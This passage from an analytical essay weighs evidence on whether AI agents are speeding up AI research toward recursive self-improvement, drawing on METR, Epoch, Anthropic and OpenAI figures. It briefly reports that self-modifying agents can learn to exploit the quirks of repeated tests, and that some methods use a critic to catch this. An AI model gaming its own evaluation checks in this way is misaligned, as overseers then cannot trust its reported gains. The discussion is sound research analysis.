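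In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and graphic design, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. In October the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models the following month. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. No model met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

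The two leading models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index but scored 17 points apart on this work. General capability is therefore a doubtful choice for the horizontal axis of an S-curve about research, because two models with similar general capability can contribute quite different amounts.

In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Relying on first attempts can make returns to effort flatten early, because an agent that stops early won't use a larger budget. METR also saw agents stop early in the speedrun, and had to set up its software to push them to continue. The models in Epoch's test also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make them poor reviewers of AI-generated research.

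*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, draws on two case studies of complete research projects. In each, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to tackle the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the result. The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the post concludes that they can't yet do the open-ended research. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have favoured their own approach. Still, early evidence from InnovationEval, a separate Epoch AI test, points the same way, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) sums it up as "No".

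Original ideas are hard for people too. METR estimates that an invented change in the speedrun took about eight times as much effort per 1 per cent gain in speed as one copied from elsewhere. Agents that are good at applying known methods can therefore take over a lot of the easier progress and leave the harder part to people.

Jay expected the curve for new research ideas to look like a step, with little benefit until AI's judgement beats that of the best researchers. If so, poor results in these tests would be only weak evidence that progress will stay slow for long, because a model just below the step contributes almost as little as one far below it. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline" would be the more useful warning.

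### Agents that rewrite themselves

Some experiments let an agent improve its own scaffold, the software around the model, instead of somebody else's training program. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese review of work on recursive self-improvement, describes several. In AIDE², a research agent edits its own program, tries the new version on AI research tasks and keeps the edit if that version does well on hidden tests. The new version then runs the next round. In eight days without human help, the agent found seven successive improvements to how it searches for solutions, uses its memory and handles long records. On four benchmarks not used in the process, the improved agent matched or beat a production research agent built by people.

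ELITE does something similar for a programming agent. Several copies of the agent try different changes, and the system reads their code and merges the compatible changes. The agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic programming jobs, rose from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent. Two rival methods that test every candidate reached 86.7 and 88.3 per cent, but took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long as ELITE, respectively. All three methods finished within three points of one another, which suggests a shared limit. That limit may be the underlying model, which ELITE left unchanged.

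Self-Rewriting lets a model edit its own weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A model with 27 billion parameters improved for eight rounds in a row and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it hadn't seen. Smaller models either didn't improve or got worse. Their results resemble the low end of the first worked curve, where a weak AI builds a successor worse than itself.

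The improvements in these experiments accumulated, but there is no good evidence that they compounded. Eight gains in a row could be shrinking towards zero or growing each round, and scores on a benchmark capped at 100 per cent can't keep rising by larger amounts for long.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the agent from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to it. The agent can keep getting better while the improver stays the same. To check whether AIDE²'s improvements compound, researchers could give its first and last versions the same starting code and budget, then compare how much each improves the code. If the last version improves it no more than the first does, eight days of self-improvement have produced a better research tool but not a faster process of improvement. If the last version improves it more,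 researchers could repeat the comparison with later versions to see whether the advantage keeps growing.

Cost is a further obstacle. Huxiu reports that in a study called RSI Tax, checking the changes accounted for 75 to 94 per cent of the total cost. Even at the lower figure, eliminating the cost of coming up with changes would make each round only a quarter cheaper. Checks that are too narrow are also a problem, because an agent that faces the same tests every round can learn their quirks. In the RRSI method, a critic looks for changes that exploit the tests, and another component removes changes that aren't worth their cost. RRSI scored up to 4.3 points higher on unfamiliar kinds of task than self-modification without these restraints.

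### From one model to the next

All of these tests end before the agent's improvements are used to build a new model. A faster training script contributes to recursive self-improvement only if a company confirms that it works at full scale, combines it with hundreds of other changes and trains a new model. That model must then be better at finding the next improvement, by enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of research.

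Some of the improvement found in a test is lost at each step before it reaches the next model, and these losses multiply. Suppose a model 1 per cent more capable finds 1.2 per cent more improvement in a test. If reviewers accept 60 per cent of it and half of that still works in a large model, only 0.36 per cent reaches the successor. The loop is therefore not super-critical, although the test result of 1.2 suggests it is. Tests could also understate the total improvement, since several small gains from different kinds of work could add up to more than any single test detects.

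A direct test would require two generations of AI. A laboratory could train one successor with the changes that its AI had found and another without them, then give both the same research problem. This might be affordable with small models, but they may be too weak to do useful research. The closest available evidence comes from inside companies, as in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

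Tests of agents also do not show whether plentiful AI labour could make up for scarce computing power. In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill proposed settling this with experiments that vary research labour and experimental computing power separately.

One version would need four groups working on the same problem. The first would have a normal team and supply of chips, the second ten times the labour, the third ten times the chips, and the fourth ten times both. Suppose labour and chips matter equally and λ, the exponent that accounts for duplicated work, is 0.6. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, so that labour replaces chips fairly easily, the group with extra labour would progress 2.4 times as fast as the first. If the elasticity is 0.5, it would progress only 1.4 times as fast.

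The group with ten times both inputs is necessary because duplicated work and a shortage of chips can both limit the gain from extra labour. If extra labour alone doubled the speed of progress, the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips could be 1 with λ at 0.6, or 2 with λ at 0.47. Ten times both inputs would make progress 4 times as fast in the first case and about 3 times as fast in the second. The group with extra chips would test whether the two inputs matter equally, as these figures assume.

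Using agents in place of the researchers would make the experiment much cheaper and measure AI labour directly. METR accidentally ran something close to part of this experiment. Its early speedrun agents had eight chips and the later ones had 32. METR noticed that the later agents spent money on thinking at about twice the rate, because they waited less for results. They also seemed to try slightly more ambitious things. METR calls these observations anecdotal, and it changed the software for running experiments at the same time.

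One of the speedrun contributors told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute", and that contributor and one other each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all of their records. But a speedrun attempt takes less than two minutes on eight chips, whereas a test near the scale of a leading model can cost millions of dollars. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the four-group experiment with larger and larger models to find out whether extra labour produces less progress as each experiment gets more expensive.

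## What AI companies' research records show

Inside an AI company, improvements made by agents go into real models, which then help with the next round of research. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on this process in 2026. The figures cover stages that outsiders can't see, but each company chose what to measure and what to release.

### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

Before Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code that the company's engineers merged into its codebase. As that share rose above 80 per cent, the amount of code grew too. According to Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The number of lines merged per engineer had hardly changed in the company's first four years.

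Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks also rose from 26 per cent to 76 per cent in the six months to May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged the results, so it may have missed some of the same mistakes as the copy that did the tasks.

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, the best agent gained only 1.5 per cent, probably because people had already removed most of the waste from that program. Anthropic warns that its result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training has not become 52 times as fast.

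In another project, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, which is the kind of loss Burtsev's surviving share describes.

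Choosing what to do next is closer to research judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answer with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's answer better than the researcher's choice in 51 per cent of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent.

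Those moments favoured Claude because Anthropic had picked ones where the researcher had made a mistake. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won about 20 per cent of the time. If a session contained equal numbers of both kinds of moment, Mythos Preview would win about 42 per cent of them. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence than either figure alone, because both models faced the same moments.

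Anthropic considers the possibility that its rising trends are the lower halves of S-curves, and that research judgement might not improve with more chips and data. It thinks this unlikely because no capability it measures has started to level off. That is weak evidence, because the early part of an S-curve is a poor guide to its ceiling. Human review has already become a bottleneck because Claude produces code faster than people can review it.

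### Inputs, process and outputs at OpenAI

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which tracks the inputs, process and outputs of research. The inputs are agents, their cost relative to human labour, and researchers' time. The process part covers research activity and what researchers think of the tools. The outputs are lines of code, experiments, and OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is the only output that measures whether the models got better.

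Use of agents has grown quickly. In September, OpenAI reported that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and one in ten was using more than $7,000 worth. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users were reaching $23,000 a day by November.

OpenAI also compared working hours and found that, until June 2026, its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, or about three-quarters of all the hours. In the earlier example with interchangeable researchers, progress became super-critical when AI supplied five-sixths of the labour. That formula doesn't apply to OpenAI's hours, because an hour of agent time is not worth an hour of a researcher's time. Even when agents succeeded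 at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time.

The September report also sorted the agents' output by stage of research. Writing code was the largest category in January. By August, agents were doing more of every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. One support team stopped holding help sessions because so few researchers came. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the agents' output.

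November's success rates were just as uneven. Udinmwen reports that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, and 79 per cent of checks on training runs. They failed 75 per cent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. This roughly fits Jay's model of overlapping curves, with AI high on some curves and low on others.

OpenAI researchers who ran experiments each ran more of them in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal, so it is unclear from the count how much of the increase came from that growth. Computing power can move easily between projects. In August, for example, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research systems for safety reasons, and in the following week the chips assigned to Astra-class work in the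 training it tracked fell by 59 per cent. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the chips that Astra-class work had lost.

### Why more code isn't the same as more progress

If a researcher spends half the week writing code, and AI makes only the coding eight times as fast, the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast.

People also write more code when it takes less effort, and much of the extra code is less valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on it without Claude, though, so the fixes did not save four years of labour. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. From the same figure, METR staff concluded that the uplift for Anthropic's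 researchers was plausibly more than twofold.

Asking researchers how much faster they work avoids counting lines of code but introduces other errors. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers. Cunningham and colleagues note that a 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI reduced engineers' productivity.

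"Four times as much" is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a strict reading, in which Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI tools if its technical staff could instead do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay calls a speed-up of that size very unlikely. Staff may instead have meant that they produce four times as much of the work AI is good at, which could speed up research much less.

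Anthropic's commercial interests are also a reason for caution. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited the company's figures, which it published days after filing to go public.

### A threshold of 15 per cent

To find out whether the feedback sustains itself, researchers need to know how much a given gain in capability adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together from all the scores, so the index can compare models tested on different benchmarks. One point is a small step, equal to Claude Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.7.

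Their calculation starts from the relation between the index and the computing power used in training. The slope is 6.5, so each doubling of computing power adds about 4.5 points. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more chips, so one extra point takes about 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

If the return to research, r, is 1, that 15 per cent gain in efficiency takes 15 per cent more research effort. So the loop sustains itself if a model that is one point better raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

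To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code, and Opus 4.8. This gives compound growth of about 9 per cent per point. Multiplying the unrounded figure by 6.5 gives a total feedback of 0.56, so each gain leads to another a little over half as large.

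The threshold of 15 per cent depends directly on r, since it equals 1/(6.5r). The estimates of algorithmic progress that the paper lists, combined with its assumption that research effort triples every year, give very different thresholds:

| Efficiency gain per year | Return to research, r | Rise in effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
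| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, 9 per cent would be enough. The conclusion reverses if efficiency improves about sevenfold a year, well within the range of published estimates.

The slope of 6.5 is also uncertain. It comes from comparing models with different amounts of computing power, and it applies to algorithms only if they help equally at every scale. Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests they don't. The estimate of research effort also leaves out the recent growth in agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. It didn't give the starting share, so this could be a rise from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent, or a much larger one.

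The 9 per cent figure is questionable because it relies on the staff survey and combines a speed-up reported for Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model, Opus 4.8. It also treats a gain in staff output as a gain in total research effort, although experiments need chips as well as people. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per index point.

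An average over 16 points could also hide a rise in the effect of each point. Suppose AI made researchers 1.4 times as productive over the first eight points, then multiplied their productivity by another 2.9 over the next eight. The average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but the gain over the second eight would average 14 per cent, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that the effect of each point is probably increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

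### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring progress directly would give a better estimate of the speed-up than asking staff. METR tried this from inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

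METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

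When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR also noted that Anthropic's models were getting close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but researchers reported "signs of life", which suggested that it could do so soon.

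Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check this finding because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Even those who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. The redacted material includes Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, which could have narrowed the 7 to 18 per cent range of thresholds more than any other figure.

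The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, and there are reasons both to do so and to be careful. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

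Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's, although its public wording suggested otherwise. In its public August report, the company said AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, in which the company put its central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

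### Could the jump have another cause?

Mythos Preview accounts for much of the apparent acceleration in public models, and one unusually large model can cause a jump like that. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, considers whether Anthropic had simply used more computing power than usual. Leaked information described Mythos Preview as the first of a new class of models, larger than the Opus series. If so, progress might slow again after this jump, though perhaps to a pace still faster than the earlier one.

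The analysis also covers the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models to the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate their scores compared with Epoch AI's independent tests. The technology writer Ramez Naam made his own adjustment, using a Claude Opus model as a reference to put the Mythos Preview score on a comparable scale. This conversion removes only the inflation that the two models share, so any increase in inflation from one model to the next would remain.

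Later evidence counts more strongly against the first doubt than the second. Mowshowitz accepts that progress in public models alone could still be a single step at Mythos, but Anthropic's unreleased models stayed on the faster trend. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR's finding on training compute also counts against the idea that larger models explain the change. The figure of 1.4 for all developers is still consistent with benchmark tuning.

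Data on time horizons give more reason for scepticism. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. By November, horizons were still growing about tenfold a year, so growth had neither slowed nor sped up. The earlier acceleration began before AI agents could do much research, so AI feedback isn't needed to explain the faster trend.

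### What a doubled pace implies about the loop

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires research to speed up by more than a factor of two, because AI helps directly with algorithms but doesn't give a company more chips. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that METR's figure therefore understates the effect on research. Linch cites estimates of about tenfold from Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, and twelvefold from Anthropic's staff.

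The inputs that Cunningham and colleagues use allow a rough check. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so algorithms supplied about two-fifths of past progress. If the old pace of progress is 1, compute contributed 0.6 and algorithms 0.4. If the pace doubles to 2 and compute grows as before, algorithms contribute 1.4. If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, the pace without it would be 1.2, with 0.6 from algorithms. In that case, AI multiplied algorithmic progress by 1.4/0.6, or about 2.3.

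The research effort behind that 2.3-fold gain depends on λ, the exponent that allows for duplicated work:

| λ | Rise in research effort | Rise per index point, over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.3 times | 5% |
| 0.6 | 4.1 times | 9% |
| 0.4 | 8.3 times | 14% |
| 0.3 | 17 times | 19% |

With λ at 0.6, METR's doubling again implies a fourfold rise in effort and 9 per cent per point. METR's result is therefore consistent with the earlier estimate and doesn't depend on a staff survey. It doesn't confirm the estimate, because a lower λ would put the figure near or above the 15 per cent threshold. Cotra's tenfold speed-up would correspond to a λ of a little under 0.4. However, Anthropic's models had probably gained more than 16 points by October, which would lower every percentage in the table. The calculation also ignores the extra difficulty that faster progress brings.

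A doubled pace is also about what a sub-critical loop would produce. With a total feedback of 0.56, a gain of 1 from outside the loop leads to further gains of 0.56, 0.32, 0.18 and so on, for a total of about 2.3 including the initial gain. Progress would eventually settle at about 2.3 times its old pace and stay there as long as Anthropic's staff and chips kept growing as before.

Linch expects more than this, arguing that a speed-up of 2 times this year means companies may soon see 4 times and then 8 times. That would follow if the feedback had passed 1, or if it were getting stronger with each model. A single doubling isn't enough to establish either condition, and Anthropic had more staff and chips throughout the period METR studied.

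Repeated measurements could distinguish the two cases. In the sub-critical case, the pace would level off at some multiple of the old one, even though AI was doing more of the work. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the pace would keep rising without extra staff or chips. Companies are unlikely to stop hiring or buying chips for an experiment, so METR would have to estimate and subtract the effect of both. The figures it would need, such as how much research computing goes to agents and how much to experiments, are ones that Anthropic redacted or that no company publishes.

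### Forecasts compared with events

Most forecasters METR surveyed in August 2025 thought the growth rate of effective compute was unlikely to triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median probability was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests.

Since the Epoch index rises roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, METR's later finding means that this growth rate had about doubled at Anthropic within fifteen months of the survey, though it had risen only 1.4-fold across all developers. A tripling may still not happen, but the forecasters' 8 per cent looks low given that one leading company was halfway there with three years left.

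Specialists also underestimated the change. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central figures imply that AI made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). Mowshowitz also puts events several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. That comparison relies on the central estimate of 2. An acceleration of 1.3, which METR would not have found surprising, would be within Greenblatt's expected range.

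In 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says it reached the goal by its own measurements. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Newer forecasts are bolder. In May 2026 Jack Clark estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. After METR's assessment, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on automation and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to automate as the work AI has already taken over. OpenAI's agents had made rapid progress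 on code and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of what they did.
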